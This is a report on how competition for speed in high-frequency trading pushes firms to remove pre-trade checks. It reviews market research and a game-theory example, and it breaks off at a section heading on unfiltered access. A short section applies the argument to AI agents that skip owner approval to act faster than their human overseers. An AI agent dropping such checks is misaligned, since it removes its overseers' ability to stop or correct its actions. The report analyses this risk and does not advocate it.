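# Competition for Speed and the Removal of Checks in Autonomous Systems

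## What is latency, and what kinds of check can it put under pressure?

Latency is the time between an event and a system's completed response to it. For stock trading, Hasbrouck and Saar (2013), in *Low-latency trading*, count the time it takes to learn of an event, produce a response and have the exchange act on it. They distinguish absolute speed, which traders need because prices move, from relative speed, which is profitable only because others are slower. Where relative speed determines who gets the gain, every competitor has an incentive to cut response time, and this incentive is called latency pressure.

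Latency matters for safety because many of the checks on automated systems take time. A check is any step, by a person or a machine, that can stop, change or reverse an automated action. Researchers and regulators have studied the conflict between speed and checks most closely in high-frequency trading (HFT), automated trading whose profit depends on reacting faster than others. AI agents, cyber defence and weapons may face a similar conflict, but there is far less data on them.

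### An order's path to the exchange

Suppose a program at a trading firm reads the latest prices, decides to buy 1,000 shares and writes the order. The firm can check the incoming data even before the program writes the order. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), guidance from a futures industry association, advises firms to test whether market data look stale or implausible and to block any order based on suspect data.

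The firm's own pre-trade checks then test the order against price, size or credit limits before it reaches the exchange. A size limit catches the typing error that traders call a fat finger. A price limit rejects an order priced too far from a reference such as the current market price. Many firms also cap their position, the total they hold at any time in the day. To check an order against this cap, the system has to count orders still waiting in the market as well as completed trades, since all the waiting orders might be filled.

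The broker comes next, and it cares about credit because it is financially responsible for its customers' trades. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires brokers to have controls that reject orders that would take the customer past a pre-set credit or capital threshold, have a price or size that looks wrong, or appear to duplicate another order. Some customers used to have unfiltered or "naked" access, which let them send orders to the exchange under the broker's name without going through the broker's pre-trade checks.

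*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) describes what happens to an order once it reaches the exchange. A gateway verifies the message and runs the exchange's own risk checks. A sequencer then merges the traffic from many gateways into a single queue for each share, and the queue feeds the matching engine, the computer that pairs buyers with sellers.

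Exchanges differ in what they check. Clark and Ranjan (2011), in *How Do Exchanges Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?*, interviewed managers at five exchanges. All five capped the size of an order and the number of messages a firm could send in a given period, and all five had a price band or something that worked like one. Only one supported limits on a firm's position during the day, which were optional, and only one had credit limits. Several managers explained that a firm selling heavily on one exchange may have bought just as heavily on another, and neither exchange can see the firm's total position.

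After the trade, the exchange sends the firm and its broker a "drop copy", a separate record of the trade, which they compare with their own books. FIA would put the credit check at this stage, because a customer may use several brokers and systems, and nobody can work out the customer's true exposure before each order leaves. The US securities rule requires a credit threshold before the order enters the market. So the same test can come before the trade in one market and after it in another, and where it sits on the path is partly a choice.

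### How a quote goes out of date

Most exchanges run a continuous order book, a list of outstanding offers to buy and sell, each with a price and a quantity. The matching engine updates the list one message at a time, in order of arrival. A new order trades immediately if its price meets an offer on the other side, and otherwise it waits. The best price trades first, and among offers at the same price, the oldest trades first.

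A market maker is a trader who keeps offers to buy and sell open to others. It earns the spread, the gap between the best price to buy and the best price to sell, which is a cost to investors. It risks leaving an offer open at its old price after circumstances change.

Suppose a market maker offers to buy 1,000 shares at £10.00 and to sell 1,000 at £10.02, when the share is worth about £10.01. News from another market then lifts its value to £10.05. The market maker's computer sends a message to cancel the £10.02 offer, and a rival's computer, reacting to the same news, sends an order to buy at £10.02. The rival's message arrives eight microseconds (millionths of a second) earlier. The matching engine executes the rival's order for 1,000 shares at £10.02, and the market maker receives a notice that it was too late to cancel. The market maker has lost 3p a share, or £30. An ordinary sale of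 that size earns it 1p a share, or £10, so it needs three such sales to recover the loss.

The sums here are invented, and most real races are worth much less, but the eight microseconds are realistic. In 2015 data from the London Stock Exchange, Aquilina and colleagues found that the winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds.

Economists call the market maker's loss adverse selection, because it traded with someone who had newer information. In older theory the other party had private information, but in this example both sides saw the same public news and the rival's message reached the queue first. The rival's gain is called latency arbitrage, which means profit from trading against a price that is briefly out of date. Because the engine processes messages one at a time, somebody collects that profit even if everyone reacts at the same instant with the same equipment.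 This is why Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of the market for the race.

Speed therefore also protects traders, so even a market maker with no wish to exploit anyone has good reason to be as fast as it can. *Limit Order Strategic Placement with Adverse Selection Risk* (Lehalle and Mounjid, 2016) models a trader who watches the balance of buying and selling interest in the order book and cancels an order when the price seems about to move against it. Latency makes these predictions less valuable, because the trader may not have time to cancel.

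Traders can reduce delay by placing their computers closer to the exchange. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010) estimates one millisecond (a thousandth of a second) of delay for every 100 miles between a trader's server and the matching engine. Some traders therefore use colocation, which means renting space for their computers beside the exchange's own. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) puts the one-way delay at about 2 microseconds for colocated customers and at least about 50 for those on other networks. The German exchange also keeps its customers' cables within 35 centimetres of one another in length, which limits the difference in signal time to 1.75 billionths of a second.

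### Checks before, during and after the action

A blocking check, such as the limits on size and price, must finish before the action goes ahead. It is the only kind that can prevent a bad order altogether, but it also delays every good order. It can also miss problems that span many orders. A faulty program can send a thousand orders that each pass the size limit but together build a ruinous position. To block the thousandth order, a firm also needs a running total, which is only as complete as the data used to calculate it.

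A parallel check runs while the action is already under way, so an order does not wait for it. Staff do this kind of check when they compare drop copies with their own records during the day, as do the exchange teams that watch for odd trading patterns. They can look across many orders and spot problems that would not show in any single one, but this does not always work. One exchange told Clark and Ranjan that it could detect a runaway algorithm only if the algorithm moved the price significantly, and that one which added to its position slowly would be hard to identify. When a parallel check finds a problem, someone can use a kill switch, which stops new orders and normally cancels those still waiting but does not undo completed trades.

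How much damage gets through depends on how fast the system acts and how long the alarm takes. The 2010 Chicago Fed briefing describes an extreme case from 2003, in which an employee at a US trading firm who had nothing to do with algorithms switched one on. The firm was insolvent in 16 seconds and took 47 minutes to find out. A limit that blocked orders from pushing the firm's total position too high might have saved it, but a monitor that needed a minute to react would not have.

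An after-the-fact check is a review made once an action is complete. After the close, some exchanges calculate how many orders each participant sent per trade. Such a review can reverse an action only if the rules permit it and the action can still be undone; otherwise, it can only help improve later actions. Exchanges may cancel a clearly mistaken trade, and the ones that Clark and Ranjan interviewed gave firms roughly 8 to 30 minutes to report it. Even then, a cancellation can leave a firm with only one of two trades it meant to offset each other.

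A person in the loop must approve each action and is therefore a blocking check. A person on the loop watches and can step in, which is a parallel check. Paper-based trading had many people in the loop. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) describes how someone looked at the order at each step and could judge whether a clerk had made a mistake. For fast electronic markets, it recommends automated controls at every step with people overseeing the process, an arrangement that moves people from in the loop to on the loop.

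That move can be partial. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that supervises US brokers, distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order, from soft blocks, which hold it until a member of staff reviews it and decides whether to release it. FINRA considers it good practice for staff to record their reasons and for a supervisor to review them separately. With a soft block, a person reviews the orders that trip a limit, while the rest go through at machine speed. The reviewer can consider circumstances that a fixed limit ignores, such as whether a client intended to place a large order. But the automatic test must pick out the right orders, because no human sees the others.

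### Which checks come under pressure

Latency pressure falls mainly on blocking checks, since the other kinds do not delay the action, and it affects some blocking checks more than others. When an exchange tests every order at its gateway, it slows all participants by the same amount, as both the Chicago Fed and Clark and Ranjan point out, so nobody loses a place in the queue. When a firm or broker runs the same test on its own server, only its own orders arrive later. The most exposed checks are therefore those that delay the action and that a single competitor can loosen by itself. Exchange checks are less exposed but still face some pressure, since exchanges compete with each other for business and their checks differ in number and duration.

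People also use the word "race" for the rush to release a product before a rival does. That rush reduces testing before the system runs, whereas latency pressure reduces the time between an event and the response to it inside a running decision loop. An AI company that shortens its safety testing to launch a model a month earlier is in a release race, even if the model itself answers slowly. Trading firms rush releases too. A few told the Chicago Fed's researchers that they altered old code and put the new strategy live within minutes. One firm added pre-trade checks after an algorithm ran out of control, then had a second runaway algorithm because of a bug introduced while fixing the first fault.

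Saving money is another motive for removing a check, and it is harder to distinguish from latency pressure. If the check became instantaneous but stayed just as expensive, the wish to save money would remain after the latency pressure had gone. Real cases can be hard to classify. Technology suppliers told Clark and Ranjan that some brokers might set no limits for customers with direct access, "in the race to get more business". This looks like a sales motive, but if those customers chose their broker for the speed of its orders, latency pressure contributed indirectly.

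Whether a delay matters depends on the margin by which competitors win. In the London data, the average race lasted 79 microseconds from start to finish, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. At Deutsche Börse, an order on the fastest route typically needs about 12 microseconds to get from the exchange's network card to the matching engine. Signals between distant cities take milliseconds. An AI model usually takes seconds to answer, and much longer to work through a task as an agent. A person's review takes minutes. An automatic check that adds 50 microseconds can therefore make a colocated trader lose the race, while a chatbot user would never notice it. People can't approve each order at trading speed, and even when they supervise the trading, many orders can go through before they intervene. Robert Colby, a former official at the US securities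 regulator, estimated in 2009 that a customer with unfiltered access could complete hundreds of thousands of trades, worth billions of dollars, in two minutes.

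## Why do traders race for microseconds, and what does the race cost?

Budish and colleagues trace the race to the rule that the matching engine handles messages one at a time. Trading floors had a similar rule, but a computer, unlike a person, can detect that one bid arrived a millionth of a second before another, so traders will pay to be slightly earlier.

Suppose ten equally fast firms see the same news at the same moment, and the news makes one firm's offer out of date. That firm, a market maker, tries to cancel the offer while the other nine try to trade against it. Each of the ten messages has an equal chance of being first in the queue, so the market maker loses nine times out of ten.

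It recovers the losses by charging ordinary investors a wider spread. In the version of the model that Aquilina and colleagues use, the spread settles where income and losses balance:

investor trades × half the spread = (public price jumps + private price jumps) × average loss per jump

A public jump is a price change that follows news everyone sees, and a private jump follows news that only one trader has. In an invented example with one share per trade, there are five public jumps and five private ones for every 100 investor trades. Each jump is 4.4p, and the market maker is too slow to escape any of them. With a half-spread of 0.4p, it earns 40p from the investors and loses 4p on each of the ten jumps (4.4p less the half-spread), so it breaks even. If public news no longer cost it anything, it would break even with a half-spread of about 0.21p. In the model, a fast market maker escapes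 some of the jumps but charges the same spread, because with a narrower one it would earn less than it could by racing for other firms' offers.

Competition does not shrink the prize, because the prize depends on how far the price jumped and how many shares were on offer at the old price, and faster firms change neither. A firm that buys a faster cable wins more races until its rivals buy the same cable. The odds then return to where they were, but every firm now has to pay for a cable.

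Budish and colleagues tested this on a futures contract traded in Chicago and SPY, a fund whose shares trade near New York. Both track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so their prices normally move together. Over a single millisecond, however, the correlation disappears, and a firm that sees the futures rise can buy SPY before its price follows. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while its profitability stayed constant, according to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Budish and colleagues valued this one trade at about $75 million a year.

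Other theorists also expect firms to spend too much on speed. Shkilko and Sokolov (2016), in *Every cloud has a silver lining*, describe a model by Biais, Foucault and Moinas (2015) in which some traders act on news before market makers can, so market makers charge everyone more. A firm deciding whether to buy speed considers its own gain but not the higher cost to others, so firms together can buy more speed than is good for the market.

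Menkveld and Zoican (2017) ask whether investors benefit when the exchange itself becomes faster. In their model, some fast traders act as market makers, others trade against market makers' outdated offers, and slow investors trade for reasons unrelated to news. Although both kinds of fast trader have the same speed, making them faster lowers the chance that a market maker's next customer is a slow investor, so market makers widen their spreads to compensate.

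### Counting the races in London

For years nobody could say how much latency arbitrage there was, because standard market data omit orders that arrive too late to trade and cancellations that arrive too late to cancel. These failed attempts don't change the order book, so they aren't recorded there. Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including replies to failed attempts, after Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to request the data. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages and cover 43 trading days between August and October 2015 for shares in the FTSE 350, an index of the 350 largest companies on the exchange.

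The researchers counted an event as a race when at least two participants sent messages about the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market. At least one participant had to be trying to trade, and the others could be trying to trade or to cancel an order. At least one message had to succeed and at least one had to fail.

The messages also had to arrive at "the same time", which is hard to define when clocks record fractions of a microsecond. The researchers counted two messages as simultaneous if the second arrived too soon for its sender to have known what happened to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest traders needed at least another 29 to respond, so the window was the sum of the two. It varied with the exchange's processing time, and the researchers capped it at 500 microseconds.

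With this definition, the average share in the FTSE 100, the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, two relevant ones would have fallen within 200 microseconds of each other only once or twice a day. The median gap between the winner and the first loser was 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's system put the winner's ahead. The average share's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day, yet races accounted for 22% of the trading volume in FTSE 100 shares.

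Six firms won 82% of the races. They also lost most often, as the theory predicts for rivals of nearly equal speed. Four of the six mainly traded against other people's offers, taking 57% of the volume traded in races and supplying 11%. The other two also did a good deal of market making. Participants outside the six supplied 58% of the volume, but they tried to cancel in only about 8% of the races that involved their offers, compared with 35% for the top six. Speed gave market makers only limited protection, and even the top six lost money on average when someone took their offers in a race.

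The average race in a FTSE 100 share was worth about £2, or half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can move). Across all shares, race profits came to 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) of trading volume, or about £4 on a trade of £100,000. Investors were paying a little over 3 basis points in effective spread, the gap between the price of a trade and the midpoint of the best prices to buy and sell. Using the model above, Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating latency arbitrage would cut this cost by 17%.

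These results depend heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. The researchers repeated the analysis with other limits:

| Longest time allowed between messages | Races per FTSE 100 share per day | Share of FTSE 350 volume in races | Race profits per £1 billion traded | Estimated fall in trading cost without races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | £20,000 | 7% |
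| Main method (about 200 microseconds on average) | 537 | 21% | £42,000 | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | £60,000 | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | £74,000 | 42% |

A longer time limit includes races between less advanced firms, but it also raises the chance that the second trader was responding to something new. Even with the shortest limit, there are about 300 races a day in each large company's shares, so the existence of the race is much more certain than its cost.

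Race profits closely tracked trading volume, so the researchers could extrapolate to other markets. They estimate profits of about £60 million a year for British shares and $4.8 billion for shares worldwide in 2018, with a global range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion that reflects the different time limits. The global figure assumes that other exchanges resemble London's in 2015, but American trading is split among many more exchanges, which creates more chances for a price to be out of date on one of them. The figure also leaves out futures, currencies and government bonds.

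Investors pay the $4.8 billion prize through wider spreads. The part that winners keep as profit is a transfer from investors to traders, but the part they spend on radio links, chips and engineers to win the next race is a loss to society, because it only changes who comes first. Aquilina and colleagues measured the prize but not how much firms spend to win it.

### Does it matter who buys the speed?

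The best defence of fast trading is that it makes trading cheaper. A market maker that can cancel quickly takes less risk with each offer, so it can offer better prices. Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues (2015), in *Trading Fast and Slow*, found this in Stockholm, where the exchange began selling its colocated customers a faster connection in September 2012. Afterwards, the effective spread fell by 2%, from 420 to 412 kronor on a trade worth 500,000, and the amount on offer at the best prices rose by 8%. Traders without colocation benefited too.

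The customers who paid for the upgrade were mainly market makers. The upgrade helped them avoid trading on old prices, but Brogaard and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to better control of inventory, the shares a market maker has bought and not yet sold. A market maker with too many shares normally lowers the price at which it will buy more. The faster connection let these firms keep offering competitive prices even when their inventories were large.

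A study of American markets by Shkilko and Sokolov suggests the opposite. In 2011 and 2012, a few trading firms had microwave links between Chicago and New York that were about 30% faster than fibre-optic cable. Heavy rain or snow along the route disrupts the signal, and the firms' systems then switch automatically to the slower cable. Such weather is unlikely to affect the value of an American share fund, so the researchers could use these interruptions to see what happens when the fastest traders briefly lose their advantage.

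The researchers combined 15-minute readings from 83 weather stations along the route with prices for the 100 most actively traded exchange-traded funds. During heavy rain and snow, prices in New York reacted to news from Chicago about two milliseconds later than usual, which matches the difference in transmission time between the microwave links and the cable. Market makers' losses from adverse selection fell by up to 6.7%, and trading costs by up to 5.2%. To test whether the weather's effect on traders' moods explained the results, the researchers repeated the analysis using only rain in Ohio, where few financial firms are based, and the results held.

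These findings are compatible because different kinds of traders bought the speed. In Stockholm, the buyers were mostly market makers. The microwave users mostly used their speed to trade on news from Chicago before market makers had received it. Both results occur in a model by Hoffmann (2014), where fast market makers escape adverse selection while slower ones suffer more of it and widen their spreads. The London races look more like the American case, since four of the six leading firms mainly took other traders' offers.

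In the winter of 2012–13, one microwave network operator stopped reserving its link for a few firms and began selling the latest prices to anyone who subscribed. Adverse selection and trading costs fell again, and this time the change lasted. Shkilko and Sokolov (2020) also find that gains from trade increased. Defenders of fast trading often cite this episode. Bill Harts, then head of a lobby group for high-speed traders, argued that the study supports the industry because unequal speed raises costs and the spread of fast technology removes the inequality.

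He is right about that link, but wider access to one technology does not end the race, because the reward for being fastest remains and the next improvement creates a new speed gap between firms. Six firms still dominated the London races in late 2015, nearly three years after the American microwave service opened up, though London is a different market.

Fast traders also correct prices. If the futures rise in Chicago, the price of SPY is too low until a trader reacts, and an investor who sells in the meantime gets too little. Foucault, Kozhan and Tham (2016) conclude from a model that this kind of arbitrage makes prices more accurate but can make trading more expensive. The benefit of accuracy is probably very small in a close race. In the median London race, the next trader would have acted 46 microseconds later if the winner had not taken part.

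Crediting the race for today's low trading costs has a similar problem. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the move from human to electronic trading made markets much cheaper to use, but they point out that most of the fall in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when the fastest traders' advantage was still milliseconds or more. Most of the saving may therefore have come from automation, which an exchange could keep without rewarding traders for being a few microseconds faster.

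The arms-race account has weaknesses. In the simple model the public signal is always right, but about a fifth of the London races showed a loss one second later, so some winners were taking a risk on uncertain information. In about 12% of races, somebody had just improved the best price, which probably set off the race. The winner may then be accepting a generous new offer from a large investor's program rather than exploiting an old one. The sums are also small for individuals. Aquilina and colleagues think households need not consider latency arbitrage when they plan their retirement savings, though it matters to large funds.

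### From microseconds to nanoseconds

The race has become much faster since 2015. Deutsche Börse publishes reaction times for Eurex, its futures and options exchange. In February 2025, the exchange's own equipment took up at least 2,787 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) of the time between sending market data and receiving a reply. In the most active products, around ten participants replied in under 2,830 nanoseconds, so their own systems took less than 43 nanoseconds. The quickest replies in the 2015 London data took 29 microseconds in all, roughly ten times as long, although the two exchanges measure at slightly different points.

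Other data also show traders reacting faster. *The need for speed*, published in 2025 by the trade magazine *Global Trading*, analysed 2.3 billion orders for futures on Germany's main share index. The proportion that traders changed within a millisecond rose from 11% in 2019 to over 17% in 2024. For shares in the bank BNP Paribas, changes within 100 microseconds almost tripled. Traders now run their fastest strategies on specialised chips that respond in tens of nanoseconds, and the head of one supplier told the magazine that a few leading firms operate at nine nanoseconds.

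A packet of market data arrives bit by bit, and the price and quantity can come up to 100 nanoseconds after the start. To avoid this delay, some firms begin sending an order as soon as the packet starts to arrive, a technique known as speculative triggering. Eurex's network switches forward a message as soon as its first bytes come in, so an early start reserves a place in the queue. If the rest of the data makes the trade unattractive, the firm redirects its half-sent message to a "discard" address, which Eurex introduced in 2020 to keep such messages out of the trading system. Firms used to decide whether to trade before sending an order, but with speculative triggering they decide while sending it and have only nanoseconds to do so.

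Traders disagree over which tactics are acceptable in the race for speed. Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, alleges that rivals flooded Eurex with deliberately corrupted messages to hold their places in the queue. Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by "corrupted" messages as HFT dispute escalates* reports Mosaic's claim that this cost other participants €75 million. Eurex says it has investigated the allegations and found no merit in them.

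Eurex nevertheless announced that from April 2026 it would change how it limits and monitors traffic on its colocation network. Global Trading's *Eurex's frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* reports that market participants expect the change to end the corrupted form of speculative triggering, which Mosaic calls CST. Global Trading also reported that the New York and Hong Kong exchanges and Cboe, another American exchange operator, had clarified that they ban the practice. In March 2026, the US securities regulator suspended Cboe's rule.

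## When does a competitor gain by dropping a check?

A check that delays a firm's orders costs the firm some races, but it also stops some expensive mistakes. The firm gains by dropping the check when:

rise in the chance of winning × prize > chance that the check would have stopped a harmful action × loss × share of the loss the firm bears

This condition is an illustration written for this report and doesn't come from a published study. The left side is the firm's average gain per race from dropping the check, and the right side is its average loss. The condition leaves out the cost of running the check, because a firm that drops a check to save money isn't responding to latency pressure. It also assumes that the firm cares only about its average profit. A firm that wants to avoid ruin might keep a check even when the average gain from dropping it exceeds the average loss.

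### Two firms racing for $2

Suppose two equally fast trading firms race for a prize of $2, close to the value of an average race in the London data. Each firm can test its order against a size limit before sending it, but the test is slow enough that a checked order always loses to an unchecked one. An unchecked order has a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error that costs the firm $500,000, all the money it has. The average loss from errors is therefore $0.50 per unchecked order, and for simplicity it is the same whether the order wins or loses.

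If both firms check their orders, each wins half the races and earns an average of $1. If only one drops the check, it wins every race and earns $1.50 after the average loss, while its rival earns nothing. If both drop it, each wins half the races again but earns only $0.50.

A firm earns $0.50 more without the check, whatever its rival does. It earns $1.50 instead of $1 if the rival still checks, and $0.50 instead of nothing if the rival has stopped. Both firms therefore drop the check, and each earns half of what it would have if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The advantage disappears once the rival does the same, as it does with a faster cable, but the risk of an accident remains.

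The accident may also cost more than the firm has. Suppose the error causes $2 million of losses. The firm loses its $500,000 and goes bankrupt, and its broker and other outsiders pay the remaining $1.5 million. The average loss per unchecked order is now $2, but the firm bears only a quarter of it, so its decision doesn't change. If both firms drop their checks, on average they earn $1 between them in each race and outsiders lose $3. If each firm had to hold enough capital to cover the whole loss, it would compare a gain of $1 with a loss of $2 and keep its check.

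### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the table changes one assumption in the original example, which does not include losses to outsiders. Where only one firm drops the check, the table lists that firm's earnings first.

| Change to the example | Both check | Only one drops the check | Both drop the check | Does dropping it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 each | $1.50 and $0 | $0.50 each | Yes |
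| The firm's own average loss rises to $1.20 | $1 each | $0.80 and $0 | −$0.20 each | No |
| The check becomes too fast to affect the race | $1 each | $0.50 and $1 | $0.50 each | No |
| The exchange runs the same check on every order | $1 each | Not possible | Not possible | No |
| The firms share the prize equally | $1 each | $0.50 and $1 | $0.50 each | No |

Dropping the check raises a firm's income by $1 per race, so a firm that expects to lose more than $1 per unchecked order should keep the check. This loss is hard to estimate when accidents are rare. If the average loss of $1.20 comes from a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1.2 million, a firm can send 100,000 unchecked orders with a 90% chance of avoiding an accident. Its managers may then conclude that the check was unnecessary.

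People may also respond less to a higher risk than such calculations imply. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied 338 people who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose safe or unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved the player forward 1.5 steps instead of one, and paid 1.4 units more than a safe one whatever the rival chose. The player ahead at the end won 100 units but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

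Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum was 60% as when it was 90%, but in a simplified version of the game, the stable strategies began with an unsafe choice at 60% and a safe one at 90%. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so, even though the immediate gain was the same either way. Weaker evidence suggested that falling behind made them take more risks. The researchers had not planned these last two analyses in advance. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without competition. It also imitates a release race rather than a race to react, and players could not harm outsiders.

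The result in the third row of the table depends on how long the check takes compared with the gap between rivals. If a checked order sometimes beats an unchecked one, a competitor gains by dropping the check only when the checked order would win fewer than one race in four. A one-microsecond check would have changed few of the London races in 2015, because the winner most often led by 5 to 10 microseconds. The same check would be a serious handicap on Eurex in 2025, where the leading firms' systems took less than 43 nanoseconds to respond. A check that always takes the same time can therefore become a disadvantage as competitors get faster.

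A firm can also pay to make its check faster. In the example, a check fast enough for the firm's orders to arrive as early as unchecked ones would be worth up to $0.50 per order, the average loss it prevents. Pressure to reduce latency can therefore lead firms to engineer better checks as well as to remove them.

Both firms should welcome a check run by the exchange, because each earns $1 instead of $0.50. They could instead agree to run the check themselves, but neither can see whether the other's computers are running it. However, firms may take their business to an exchange without a check. They also have less reason to keep their own checks if the exchange catches most of the same errors. Losing a firm's own check is a problem if it would also have caught errors that the exchange can't see, such as an excessive total position across several markets.

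Sharing the prize removes the incentive to drop the check even if the shares are unequal. As long as the loser receives more than $0.50 of the $2, the extra income from coming first is too small to justify the average loss from an unchecked order.

### Does competition force people out of the loop?

Competitors are most likely to drop checks when the first to act takes most of the prize and a check is slow compared with the gap between rivals. They are also more likely to do so if accidents are rare and outsiders bear part of the harm, and if nobody imposes the same check on all competitors.

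Some AI researchers claim more broadly that competition pushes automated systems to act faster than people can react. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of what can go wrong when AI agents interact, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write that competitive pressures "necessitate automated trading agents that act much faster than their human overseers", which leaves people less chance to react when something goes wrong. Their main example is the 2010 flash crash, a sudden fall in American share prices to which high-frequency traders contributed. They expect more instability of this kind in systems with many fast AI agents. They also expect autonomous, adaptive agents to have a competitive advantage over systems with humans in the loop. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026) likewise gives high-frequency trading and cyber defence as tasks for which people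 react too slowly.

The condition supports this claim when a person has to approve every trade, because a firm that waited for approval would win almost no races. Even if unchecked orders were dangerous enough to make approval worthwhile, a firm that required it would in effect stop competing on speed.

The claim is weaker for other kinds of check. People can set limits in advance that a computer applies in microseconds or less, and they can monitor trading "on the loop" without delaying orders. A firm can therefore take people out of the loop and still keep many checks, although the remaining ones may miss problems a person would have noticed. "Necessitate" is also too strong, because the pressure comes partly from market rules. An exchange that stopped rewarding the first message to arrive would reduce the gain from speed.

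Outside trading, whether an agent gains by dropping a check depends largely on whether the task rewards being first. If two AI agents are trying to buy the last pair of tickets to a concert, the one that stops to ask its owner for approval may lose them. If the agents are instead choosing home insurance for their owners, they aren't competing for the same policy, and waiting an hour for approval does little harm. The agents may be equally fast and autonomous in both cases, but only the ticket purchase puts them under latency pressure.

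*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that only actors willing to compromise safety stay in the race. This is true in the original example, because a firm that keeps its check earns nothing once its rival has dropped its own. With an average loss of $1.20, however, two firms without checks each lose $0.20 per race and should eventually go out of business. A careful firm may struggle to survive until then, because its rivals may go years without an accident while it wins no races and still has to pay its staff. Competition can therefore eliminate careful firms even when dropping the check loses money in the long run.

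### Do hurried competitors do worse work?

In the example, an unchecked order is as good as a checked one unless it causes an accident. In practice, hurrying can also make ordinary decisions worse.

Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2020), in *Speed Traps*, tested this in a laboratory market with 746 students. Buyers and sellers could make offers at any time, and each knew only what the goods were worth to them or cost them. In some markets, computer programs replaced some of the human traders. The programs used a simple rule to adjust their prices in response to other traders' offers and trades. The fast version acted about once a second and the slow version about once every five seconds.

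In markets with three people and three fast programs on each side, speed helped buyers but not sellers. Fast buyers captured 30% of the total gains from trade and human buyers 25%, while fast sellers captured 20% and human sellers 24%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the fast sellers offered their goods too cheaply at the start, and that quick buyers took advantage.

The fast programs did much worse when they filled all six places on one side of the market and people filled the other. As buyers, they captured 17% of the gains, compared with 53% for slow programs and 50% for people. As sellers, they captured 14%, compared with 43% for slow programs and 49% for people. The gap between slow and fast programs was even wider when there was a single seller, who could hold out for a high price. A slow program in this role captured 86% of the gains, and a fast one captured 33%.

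These results suggest that faster traders don't always do better. A fast buyer can beat slower buyers to a cheap offer, but when all six buyers are fast, none has that advantage, and their speed mostly helps the sellers. However, the experiment didn't test what happens when a trader removes a check, because the slow programs acted less often but didn't use the extra time to examine their orders. Even the fast programs were tens of thousands of times slower than the leading traders in London.

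Research on scientists provides better evidence that competitors cut back on careful work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish them first. In the paper's model, a scientist who spends longer on a project produces better work but runs a greater risk that a rival will publish first. Scientists rush more when the reward for coming first is much larger than the reward for coming second, when rivals start at nearly the same time, and when a rival is likely to exist. The first two conditions resemble those under which traders would drop checks.

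The researchers tested the model on about 20,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on its precision and its fit to the experimental data. They used facts known before a project began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. Structures with high predicted citations were about 60% more likely to be in a race than those with low predicted citations. Scientists also finished the high-citation group more than two months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

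Important proteins might be harder to study. To separate difficulty from competition, Hill and Stein compared ordinary laboratories with publicly funded groups whose task was to map as many proteins as possible. These groups cared less about being first and published papers on only about a fifth of their structures. Quality fell with importance in both settings, but more steeply in the ordinary laboratories. From the difference, Hill and Stein estimate that competition made scientists finish important structures over four months sooner and lowered the quality of those structures by 0.4 standard deviations. The estimate assumes that important proteins are equally hard for both kinds of laboratory. Adjusting for measures of a protein's size and complexity made little difference to the result.

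Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how competitive a project seemed to researchers in several fields. When researchers believed a project was very competitive, they worked faster and did fewer quality control checks. This is close to the behaviour the condition predicts. However, scientific races last months or years, and a survey can't show exactly what people do in the laboratory.

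Other laboratories bore part of the cost. Scientists recovered most of the lost quality by studying the same proteins again, but repeating a typical structure costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the rushed structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

The reward for publishing first caused this rush, but scientists overestimated it. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, identified 1,611 races in which separate teams had finished the same structure before either published it. The losing paper received 44% of the pair's citations, 21% fewer than the winner. The 822 structural biologists they surveyed expected, on average, a loss of 59%. Respondents also put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%. If trading firms misjudge their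 races in the same way, they may drop checks even where the actual gain is too small to justify it.

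## Did fast traders remove checks to gain speed?

Many did. Until 2011, some American brokers sold unfiltered access, which let trading firms skip the brokers' pre-trade checks. Trading firms also told researchers that they ran fewer checks on some of their own strategies to reduce latency. It is much less clear that competition for speed caused two of the best-known trading accidents of the period, at MF Global in 2008 and Knight Capital in 2012.

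### Unfiltered access

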